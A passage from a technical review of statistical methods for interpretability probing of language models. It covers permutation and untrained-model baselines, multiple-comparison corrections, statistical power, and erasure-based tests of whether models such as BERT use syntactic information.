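### From an outlier to a linguistic property

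An outlying singular value shows that a matrix differs from independent noise in some direction, but not what that direction represents. It could reflect word frequency, position in the sentence or text length. For example, one of the five factors in the questionnaire study contains ten items from four different traits, including "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas". These items seem to share negative wording rather than a personality trait.

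Overlaps between heads have the same limitation. In the analysis by Yamagiwa and colleagues, head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small stands out for its unusually high overlaps with many earlier and later heads, but it attends mainly to the current token, a pattern that requires no grammar. To connect such a head or direction with syntax, a researcher would need labelled examples in sentences matched for length and word position, such as the same nouns used as subjects and as objects.

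## Statistical tests for layers and heads

An untrained model or a random matrix gives one score to compare with a result, but a single score doesn't show how much such scores vary by chance. A statistical test uses many null scores and counts how often they match or exceed the real one. The harder steps are choosing a null model that fits the claim and allowing for the fact that researchers usually test every layer or head and report the best.

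### From null scores to a p-value

Suppose a probe labels 72% of the test examples correctly. The researcher repeats the experiment B times under a null model and calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 199 null scores reach the observed score of 72%, p is 4/200, or 0.02. The formula adds 1 to both numbers because, under the null hypothesis, the observed score is one more draw. Without the added 1s, p could be zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

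A test with B null draws cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1). *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compared five sets of text representations using 200 null draws each. No null score reached the real score for any set, so all five got p = 1/201 = 0.00498. These p-values can't show which set is best.

### Shuffled labels and untrained copies

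A *permutation test* keeps the hidden states fixed and shuffles the labels among them. After each shuffle, the researcher retrains the probe and scores it on held-out examples. The null hypothesis is that the labels are independent of the hidden states.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. Such a probe could have fitted any labels, so the test reran the entire procedure for 200 shuffles of the labels at each layer. This included five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the examples, tests it on the rest, and rotates until every example has been tested. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) describes a test that also retuned the classifier's settings for each of 1,000 shuffles. Tuning only on the real labels would give the real score an advantage over the null scores.

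The other main test keeps the labels but replaces the model with copies whose weights are random, either throughout or only above the embeddings. Its null hypothesis is that the trained model scores no differently from these copies.

An untrained model can pass a permutation test, since probes on random networks often do much better than guessing. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measured how well the representations of different models align, and every comparison beat all 1,000 shuffles, including comparisons that involved an untrained image model. Beating shuffled labels therefore shows that hidden states and labels are related, but testing whether training created the relation requires the comparison with untrained copies.

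### BERT against 100 random copies

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of places tested found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) looks for the same kind of false result in neural networks. In its opening example, a BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in its hidden states correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected), and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

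The main experiments compare linear probes on BERT-Base with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. The sentiment probes received the average hidden state of each of 1,000 sentences, and the part-of-speech probes received individual tokens from 500 sentences. Both experiments used ten-fold cross-validation at every layer.

On sentiment, every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from them. According to the paper, the other layers still contain information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives passing through random layers, so the test measures only what the trained model adds.

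The result for sentiment also needs careful interpretation. A review with the word "awful" is probably negative, and a probe can recognise that word in a random network. BERT's advantage over the copies also grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have made it significant. The paper suggests a task that a probe can't solve from the words alone, which would be a fairer test of what the layers contribute.

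A third experiment compared Pythia-160M with 100 copies that had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, which fell to about 38% by the last layer of the random copies. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. The final trained layers were still about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, mainly because the random copies scored almost the same as one another.

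### False positives among many layers or heads

With a cut-off of 0.05, a test has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. Across 17 independent layers with no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%. Across the 144 heads of BERT-Base, the expected number of false positives is 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. Testing each head for four roles, as Pande and colleagues did, could raise that number to 28.8.

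The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 144 heads, each p-value must be at most 0.05/144 = 1/2,880, so the test needs at least 2,879 null draws, and with that many the real score must exceed all of them. The comparison of BERT with 100 copies can't give a p-value below 1/101, or 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires 0.0042 or less, so no layer could have passed. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports 120 tests with an overall cut-off of 0.01, so each p-value had to be at most 1/12,000.

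Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive just as well but is less strict. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/m, finds the last one that passes, and accepts it together with all smaller ones. Here are the three methods on invented p-values for eight layers:

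| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 0.200 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 0.450 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 0.800 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Layers accepted** | **1** | **2** | **5** |

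A test needs enough random draws for its smallest possible p-value to stay below the significance threshold after correction for multiple tests. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared removing one direction from a model's hidden states with removing each of 500 random directions. The smallest possible p-value was 1/501, which Holm's correction for eight tests multiplies by eight, giving 0.016. This is below 0.05, so 500 draws were enough.

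Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense for a list of heads that someone will examine further, where a few false positives do little harm. It is less suitable for a claim about one head, since that head may be a false positive. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) counts a difference between content words and function words as significant at a given depth only if it passes the false discovery rate correction and also has the same direction in each of four models.

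### The maximum statistic

Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, but Bonferroni ignores this. If all 17 layers of a model were identical, there would really be only one test, but Bonferroni would still divide by 17. The *maximum statistic* adjusts for the similarity automatically:

1. Shuffle the labels once and use the same shuffle at every layer.
2. Retrain the probes and record only the highest score of any layer.
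3. Repeat this B times.
4. Compare each layer's real score with the B recorded maxima.

If the layers are nearly identical, the maximum is hardly higher than a single layer's score and the correction is small, but if they vary independently, the maximum is much higher and the correction is larger. The number of null draws no longer has to grow with the number of tests, so 100 can be enough even for 144 heads.

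In untrained copies of a model, probe accuracy can fall with depth, so the maximum score across layers would usually come from an early layer and set too high a threshold for later ones. To correct for this, researchers need to subtract each layer's mean null score and divide by the standard deviation of that layer's null scores before taking the maximum.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied the maximum statistic to the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B to find heads in which the distances between demographic groups match the differences between their survey answers. For each of six kinds of group, the best head's correlation had to exceed 95% of the maxima from shuffled data. This threshold ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 across the six kinds. The best heads' correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, and each exceeded its threshold.

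The highest score among many layers or heads can be statistically significant and still be an overestimate, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be one that luck has raised (the winner's curse). When Robbani used some of the prompts or groups to choose the head and the others to score it, the correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63. The choice of head was also uncertain, since for one kind of group the original top head came first in only 87 of 200 random splits.

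The same problem affects probes for syntax. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested whether probes can tell who is to leave in "John told Mary to leave" (Mary) and "John promised Mary to leave" (John). They used 48 such sentences in three languages and reported the best accuracy over all layers and five combinations of tokens, which they acknowledge is optimistic. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the best accuracy was 0.625, or 30 of 48. With 16 layers, that was the best of about 80 results. The best of 80 independent guessers would typically get about 32 right. The results are correlated, so the best score expected by chance is probably somewhat lower, but without testing that maximum against chance, 30 is no evidence that the probe found anything.

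### Idioms in two small models

Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) probed Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B for the difference between 20 idioms, such as "bite the bullet", and 20 conventional sentences, such as "the dog is outside". At every layer, they averaged the hidden states of each sentence and kept the 15 entries that contributed most to the variation among sentences. A linear classifier then predicted the type of sentence from these entries, with five-fold cross-validation.

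Llama's accuracy peaked at 97.5% (39 of 40 sentences) in layers 12 to 16. Gemma's peaked at 85% (34 of 40) at layer 0, the embeddings, and fell to about chance at the last layer. Bollepally and colleagues report permutation tests with p < 0.05 for the peak layers, but do not give the number of shuffles.

These p-values are not corrected for choosing the best of 17 layers in Llama and 27 in Gemma, but the correction hardly matters here. Coin flips would get at least 34 of 40 right about four times in a million, and multiplying by 27 gives roughly 1 in 9,000. Cross-validated scores vary more than coin flips, but that probability is small enough to allow for the extra variation. The two types of sentence almost certainly differ in a way that the hidden states reflect.

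The tests do not show that this difference reflects idiomatic meaning. An idiom's meaning belongs to the whole phrase, and at layer 0 Gemma has not yet combined any words. The 85% must therefore come from the individual words, or from something simpler such as sentence length. A better dataset would use the same phrase literally in one context and figuratively in another.

Tests against chance also don't show which layer is most accurate, because they don't compare layers with each other. To compare two layers, a researcher can look at the sentences that only one of them gets right. If the same layer is right on all of these sentences, five sentences give a two-sided p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03. With 40 test sentences, two layers must therefore differ by at least six sentences, or 15 percentage points, for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level.

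A *bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty about which layer is the peak. The researcher draws 40 sentences at random with replacement from the original 40, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the layer profile and notes the best layer. After a thousand repetitions, the range that contains 95% of the best layers is a confidence interval for the peak. All copies of a sentence must stay in the same cross-validation fold, or the probe will be tested on sentences it was trained on. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of invented references, reports such intervals for the peak layers of its probes. For Llama's idioms, the interval would probably be wide, because five layers share the top score.

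### What counts as one observation

A p-value also depends on which observations are independent, and tokens often are not. In the study of positional bias, the null model shuffled the labels "content word" and "function word" among individual tokens. But the real labels are set by word, so "the" is a function word every time it occurs. Shuffling among tokens gives different labels to occurrences of the same word, which can make the null scores vary too little and the p-values too small. Shuffling by word, as in a control task, would avoid this.

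Examples that share other material need the same treatment. In a further experiment, Robbani replaced the head outputs at one layer with those from a prompt about a different group, and measured the effect on 240 test items, which came from only 12 pairs of groups. For the kind of group with the clearest effect, the corrected p-value was 0.0005 when each item counted as an observation and 0.066 when each pair counted as one.

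Lu and colleagues used 48 sentences, which form 16 groups of translations. When they resampled whole groups, the 95% intervals for single accuracies were 0.23 to 0.42 wide. The sentences also share verbs. All eight German "promise" sentences use the same one, so a probe could succeed by memorising verbs. They therefore trained probes on some verbs and tested them on others. At layer 17 of Qwen3-14B, accuracy on "promise" sentences fell from 1.000 to 0.889 for a probe that received only the verb's hidden state. In the six smaller models, the probes' accuracy at their best layers fell by at least 0.30. Testing on new verbs controls well for memorised verbs, but it doesn't correct for choosing the best layer.

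Layers are not independent observations either. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* reports a correlation of 0.763 between layer number and probe performance for one part of a reference, with p = 3.87 × 10⁻⁷. The calculation treats each layer as separate evidence, so any smooth rise across similar layers would produce a tiny p-value, even if another set of examples gave a different curve.

Probe results also vary because probes start from random weights. This variation is small with plenty of data. In a pilot for *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023), syntax probes with three random seeds and five sets of nonsense sentences per language had a standard deviation of at most 0.35 points. The variation can be large with 48 sentences, where Lu and colleagues got scores of 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 from three seeds on the same layer of one Gemma model. Averaging over seeds gives a steadier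 estimate, but running twenty seeds on the same 48 sentences does not produce twenty independent experiments.

Testing a claim about BERT's training method, rather than about one set of weights, requires several trained models. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT-Base that differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. They also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples models and test examples together and averages the scores of the drawn models on the drawn examples. They used 1,000 repetitions. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the effect has the wrong sign.

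They demonstrated it on gender bias, using coreference classifiers trained on the frozen models. Their measure was the correlation between the classifiers' bias for each of 60 occupations and the real proportion of women and men in it. It ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 models, although their accuracy hardly varied (62.6% ± 1.2). A researcher with only one BERT could have found almost any amount of bias. Sellam and colleagues then compared two ways of training on text with swapped pronouns, which reduced the correlation to 0.256 and 0.192. Whether the second was better depended on what they resampled:

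| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Models only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Linguistic probes seem more stable than this measure of bias. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Scores for seven tasks, including parts of speech, dependencies and coreference, developed similarly across runs. Only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy on general tests, and both had sudden jumps in training error. However, the probes combined all the layers, so the scores don't show whether a property is in the same layer in each run. Rivière and Trott found that heads can move when the smallest Pythia is retrained.

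### Power and effect size

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. When power is low, a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no effect, and significant results tend to overestimate the effect because estimates reach significance only when chance has made them too large.

*On the data requirements of probing* measured power for comparisons between probes. It used McNemar's test, which considers only the examples that the two probes classify differently:

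χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of examples that only the first probe gets right, and c is the number that only the second gets right. Suppose b is 30 and c is 18 in a set of 400 sentences. The probes' accuracies differ by 3 percentage points, χ² is 3 and p is 0.08. With 1,600 sentences in the same proportions, the difference is still 3 points, but χ² is 12 and p is 0.0005.

To estimate power, researchers repeatedly draw test sets of a given size from a larger collection and count how often the result is significant. For predicting tense, 1,024 test sentences were too few to distinguish BERT reliably from GloVe word vectors, but 4,096 were enough. Many probing datasets are smaller than that, and two layers of one model often differ less than BERT and GloVe do.

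The paper also proposes a formula for calculating from a small pilot study how much training data is needed, but it is less useful than the simulation. For the same comparison, the formula gave about 300,000 examples, when 16,384 were enough. It also miscounts the possible probes. A probe with D + 1 weights, each with 2³² possible values, can take (2³²)ᴰ⁺¹ forms, but the paper counts 2³² × (D + 1). With the correct count, the guaranteed margin of error in the paper's own example exceeds 100%, which makes the guarantee meaningless.

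Effect sizes can also be misleading if a researcher reports only the largest. Bollepally and colleagues calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, for entries of the hidden states. The highest averages over layers were 1.94 in Llama and 1.24 in Gemma, which they interpret as better discrimination in Llama. But with 20 sentences of each type and 1,152 independent entries of pure noise, the largest d at a single layer would typically be about 1.2. An average over layers could be this high by chance only if the noise persisted from layer to layer, which is possible because neighbouring layers are similar. The noise level for Llama is also about 1.2, well below its highest average, but Gemma's highest average could be mostly a result of selecting the largest of many values.

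### A procedure for testing and reporting

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report their null models, their uncertainty and the scope of their claims. For a layer profile or a search through heads, the following steps would do this:

1. Write down the claim and choose a null model that matches it. Use shuffled labels to test whether hidden states and labels are related, untrained copies to test what training adds, and fixed offsets to test whether a head does more than follow position.
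2. Before looking at the results, fix the layers or heads, the probe, the score and the unit of observation. If sentences share a template, a verb or a source, shuffle and resample them as a group.
3. Decide on the smallest difference that would matter, and use a pilot study to estimate how many examples would detect it with a power of 0.8.
4. Run about 1,000 shuffles, or as many untrained copies as is practical. Use each draw at every layer, and repeat all steps that depend on the labels.
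5. Use the maximum statistic for a claim about the best layer or head, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method for a list of candidates.
6. Score the chosen layer or head on examples that played no part in choosing it, and give a bootstrap interval for the peak layer.
7. Average over several probe seeds. If the claim is about a type of model, repeat the experiment on separately trained models and resample these as well.
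8. Publish the scores of all layers or heads next to their baselines, with the number of tests and null draws, and give an interval for each important difference in the original units, such as percentage points of accuracy.

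## Whether models use what probes find

In "The flight to the islands was late", the verb is singular because "flight" is, and the plural "islands" should not affect it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calls the number of "flight" a causal property, because it governs the verb, and the number of "islands" a nuisance property. A probe might recover both from the hidden state just before "was", each with a tiny p-value, so a significant probe score is not enough to distinguish a causal property from a nuisance property.

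The problem affects much of the evidence, since the review by Graichen and colleagues includes 147 studies that probe for syntax. Researchers have studied it by training networks on data in which a property is useless, by comparing probe scores with grammatical behaviour, and by removing information from hidden states.

### Properties that the training task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a collection of about 393,000 training pairs, they selected those in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in this selection, it can't help with the task. They made two similar selections, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained networks on the same number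 of pairs from the full collection. Then they probed all the networks on separate sentences in which the property did vary.

The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for an LSTM that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: property varied in training | Constant in training | Random initial word vectors: property varied in training | Constant in training |
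|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probes were almost equally accurate whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of their accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, which already contained the property. Without those vectors, the probes still did better than guessing, and they could not have memorised the relevant words, because none occurred in both the training and test sets. Some present-tense verbs probably remained in the sentences selected to be uniform, because the selection rules agreed with the labels in the probing data only 88% to 89% of the time.

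A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial strings. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect whether it was present with accuracy far above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less information about *c* but did the task equally well. A network with spare capacity may therefore keep information simply because nothing in its training removes it.

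None of these networks were transformers, and predicting words is a much broader task than comparing two sentences. Tense and number help predict words, so it is hard to find a grammatical property that would be useless to a language model. The experiments show that a probe can score high on a property the network does not use, but they do not show how common this is in BERT or Llama.

### Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour

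If models rely on the syntax trees that probes recover, one might expect models with more accurate trees to be better at grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoders, 7 encoders and 4 encoder-decoders. They used BLiMP, which tests whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Its 67 sets cover 13 grammatical phenomena, and each set contains 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself".

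They trained three probes on the Penn Treebank. One was the structural probe of Hewitt and Manning. The orthogonal probe is similar, but it only rotates the hidden states and rescales each axis. The head-word probe picks the word that each word depends on. They chose a layer for each model by its treebank score and applied the probe there to the grammatical sentence of every BLiMP pair. A regression then predicted the models' BLiMP accuracy from their attachment scores. The correlations below follow from the published regression results:

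| Probe | Slope | p-value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.28 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.26 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.00 |

A slope of 0.133 means that an attachment score 10 points higher goes with a BLiMP accuracy 1.3 points higher. All three probes had slightly negative slopes for subject-verb agreement, which seems to depend directly on syntax.

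The only significant results for single phenomena were for pairs like "themselves" and "itself", with the structural and orthogonal probes (p = 0.019 and 0.002 after correction). Agarwal and colleagues distrust these results because a control probe, trained to predict how similar two words are in meaning, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so isolated correlations can arise without syntax. But the control probe did not predict accuracy on "themselves" and "itself", and adding it to the regression hardly changed the structural probe's slope, so it is a reason for caution but does not explain the result.

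Agarwal and colleagues also examined single links between words. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the model needs to connect "aggravate" with "prints", not "vase". They tested whether the structural probe found such links and whether the model preferred the correct sentence in each pair. In three of four difficult sets, most models passed one test but failed the other on 40% to 60% of the pairs. They conclude that syntax probes do not predict grammatical performance and that direct tests such as BLiMP remain the gold standard.

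With only 32 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.28 runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, so the data don't exclude a moderate relationship. The uncertainty is probably greater than this interval suggests, because several models come from the same family and are not independent.

The disagreement on single links is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model each succeed. If the probe finds the link in 50% of the pairs and the model is right on 90%, they must disagree on 40% to 60%, however closely their successes are related. The correlation between their successes within each set would be more informative.

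A more basic reply is that comparing models does not test what any one model uses. If all 32 models relied on syntactic information and all had enough of it, small differences in attachment scores would not affect their behaviour. The probe might also examine the wrong layer, since the layer from which it recovers the best complete trees need not be the one that determines the verb's form. Agarwal and colleagues note that they tested only English and did not intervene in the models. Their result still undermines the common practice of treating a higher attachment score as a sign that a model has learned more grammar.

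### Probes for grammaticality

A probe can also be trained to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the last token to separate the originals from the damaged copies. They compared the probe's scores with the model's sentence probabilities, adjusted for length, on test sets written or collected by linguists.

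The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, one of six decoders in the study. The measure is accuracy for pairs and, for single sentences, the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both. The ranges for CoLA and SyntaxGym are 95% intervals. The intervals for the other test sets are at most 0.02 wide.

| Test set | Measure | Sentence probability | Probe |
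|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English) | Pairs | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| BLiMP (English) | Single sentences | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| CoLA (English) | Single sentences | 0.62–0.65 | 0.79–0.81 |
| SyntaxGym (English) | Single sentences | 0.49–0.54 | 0.67–0.71 |
| BLiMP-NL (Dutch) | Pairs | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| SLING (Chinese) | Pairs | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| RuCoLA (Russian) | Single sentences | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The probe was trained only on English, so its success in Chinese and Russian suggests that grammaticality has a partly shared form across languages. But Gemma-2-9B is a favourable case. In OLMo-3-7B, the probe's lead on BLiMP pairs was only about one percentage point. In all six models, sentence probability still did better than the probe on ellipsis and on pairs like "themselves" and "itself".

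Probability is at a disadvantage when sentences are judged one at a time, because a grammatical sentence about a rare topic can be less probable than an ungrammatical one about a common topic. Comparing the sentences in pairs controls for this. The probe was also trained on tens of thousands of sentences labelled good or bad, whereas the model was never trained to separate them.

The probe's score reflects more than probability. It did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", and the rank correlation between the two scores on BLiMP was only 0.23 to 0.31. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models distinguish grammaticality from likelihood to some extent. But the better the probe does relative to the model's own output, the less we can infer from its score about what determines that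 output. The model may not use some of the information the probe finds, or it may use it along with word frequency and plausibility, which can outweigh grammar in the final probability.

In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a simpler probe on 25 decoders. They subtracted the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and used the resulting direction to classify new sentences. The direction generalised across many grammatical phenomena and, to some degree, across languages.

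Li and Kim used the token before an error as a check. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong before "likes", so a probe on the previous token should fail. Scores at that position were within 3% of those from probes trained on shuffled labels, so Li and Kim required a probe to beat the shuffled version by at least 5% as well as significantly. The margin matters more than the significance test because they treated 100 runs on overlapping samples as independent, which can make tiny differences significant.

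### Amnesic probing

To test for use directly, researchers change the hidden states and observe the model's predictions. Setting whole vectors to zero, as in the experiments with magnets in BERT, removes everything in them. A narrower method removes one direction at a time. If w is a direction of length 1, the altered hidden state is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). A linear probe that depends only on w now gives the same output for every hidden state.

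Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to the last layer of BERT-Base. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the part of speech, and remove the directions it uses.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always choosing the most frequent label.
3. Pass the altered hidden states to BERT's word-prediction step and measure its accuracy.
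4. Repeat the measurement after removing the same number of random directions from the original hidden states.

If removing the property's directions harms word prediction more than removing random directions does, the property's directions matter for that prediction. The table gives the results in per cent. With intact hidden states, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Most frequent label | Word accuracy: property removed | Word accuracy: random directions removed |
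|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information clearly reduces word accuracy more than removing random directions does. For dependency links, this comparison is not very informative, because removing 738 of the hidden state's 768 directions leaves almost nothing of it, whether or not the directions are random. Phrase boundaries are the best example of information that is encoded but not used, since probes recover them easily but removing them does not reduce word accuracy. This result covers only the prediction step after the last layer,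 and earlier layers may still have used the boundaries.

Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between probe accuracy for a property and the damage from removing it (about 0.09, p = 0.87). With only six properties, however, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant.

BERT could see the words it was predicting in this experiment, so it mostly had to copy them. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word, accuracy was 57.0% with intact hidden states. It fell to 33.3% when they removed information about the 12 parts of speech from those states, and to 54.6% when they removed random directions instead. The drop was largest for grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, compared with a fall from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In one sentence, the altered model predicted "rotate" instead of "and".

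### A more precise erasure

Repeated probing removes so many directions that it can destroy unrelated information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and added narrower methods. Mean projection removes only one direction per class, the line between the average hidden state of that class and the average of the others. For 12 parts of speech, it removes 12 directions, whereas repeated probing needed 240 projections. The table compares word accuracies in per cent, again with 94% for the intact model:

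| Property | Repeated probing: property removed | Random directions removed | Mean projection: property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With repeated probing, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of the three cases. Elazar and colleagues had found the opposite in both of those cases, so the control's result can depend on details of the run. With mean projection, targeted removal always did more harm than random removal, and new linear probes could recover almost nothing about the property. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, caused even smaller drops, of 4 to 23 points.

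These results support the claim that BERT uses syntactic information, but much less than originally reported. Erasing dependency links lowers performance by 7 to 15 points instead of 87.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the altered model the correct labels and retrained its output step. After mean projection, accuracy recovered to about 97% for all three properties. After repeated probing, it recovered to only 87% for dependency links, which suggests that the method had removed much more than the links.

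Random directions are a weak baseline for these narrow methods. Twelve random directions contain on average 12/768, or 1.6%, of a hidden state's squared length, whereas the directions between class averages may contain far more. A fairer comparison would use random directions along which the hidden states vary as much as they do along the directions between class averages. Removing directions that separate arbitrary groups of words, as in a control task, would also show how much of the damage comes from losing word identity.

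### The refitting test

*Refit the Probe* explains why removing only the one direction that a probe uses doesn't show whether the model needed the information the probe reads. Some researchers take a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that it did, and no drop as evidence that it didn't, but neither conclusion follows. Suppose a hidden state contains the value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. Removing that direction gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry.

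If the later layers use the first entry, the model fails even though the information is still available. If they use the second, the model is unaffected even though it depends on y. The refitting test checks whether the information is gone by training a new probe on the altered hidden states.

The paper applied the test to small transformers and other networks trained on artificial tasks. In the parity task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd. In another task, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. After one direction was removed, newly trained probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs, so the removal had not erased the information.

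In the main analysis of parity, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, but removing up to 100 directions by repeated probing reduced the transformer's by 94.5%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by 0.1%. An appendix reports a drop of about 32% after removing a single direction from a transformer on the same task, so the effect of removing one direction seems to depend on the procedure.

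On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions out of 128 reduced the transformer's performance by 59%. The comparison is clearer with 32 directions, where targeted removal reduced performance by 83% and random removal by 4%. One network trained on parity clearly encoded information it didn't need. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance, but the network still solved the task.

The refitting test matters most for claims that a model needs some information. If removing one direction causes a large drop in performance, and removing random directions with similar variation causes little, this can still be good evidence that the model normally *uses* that direction. It doesn't show that the model has no other copy of the information, or that the direction contains only the property in question. A small drop is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, unless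 a new probe also fails to find it. Even then, the information may remain in a nonlinear form.

Language models probably also encode information redundantly. Wang and colleagues found that even small random subsets of hidden-state entries were enough to train a useful grammaticality probe, so removing one direction would hardly erase the information about grammaticality.

### Agreement and disagreement about layers

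Probing and erasure both indicate that part-of-speech information is present in BERT and matters for predicting words, but the two methods give different results across layers. When the input words are not masked, probes identify the 12 parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. But Elazar and colleagues found that erasing this information at layer 11 lowered word-prediction accuracy by 41 points, far more than at any other layer. When the words were masked, erasure had the largest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract the parts of speech accurately only in the later layers.

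*Refit the Probe* reports a similar gap for nested brackets in a fine-tuned Pythia-160M. The probe was most accurate at the last layer (layer 11, counting from 0), but removing its direction did the most harm at layer 7. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore a poor guide to where an intervention will have the largest effect.

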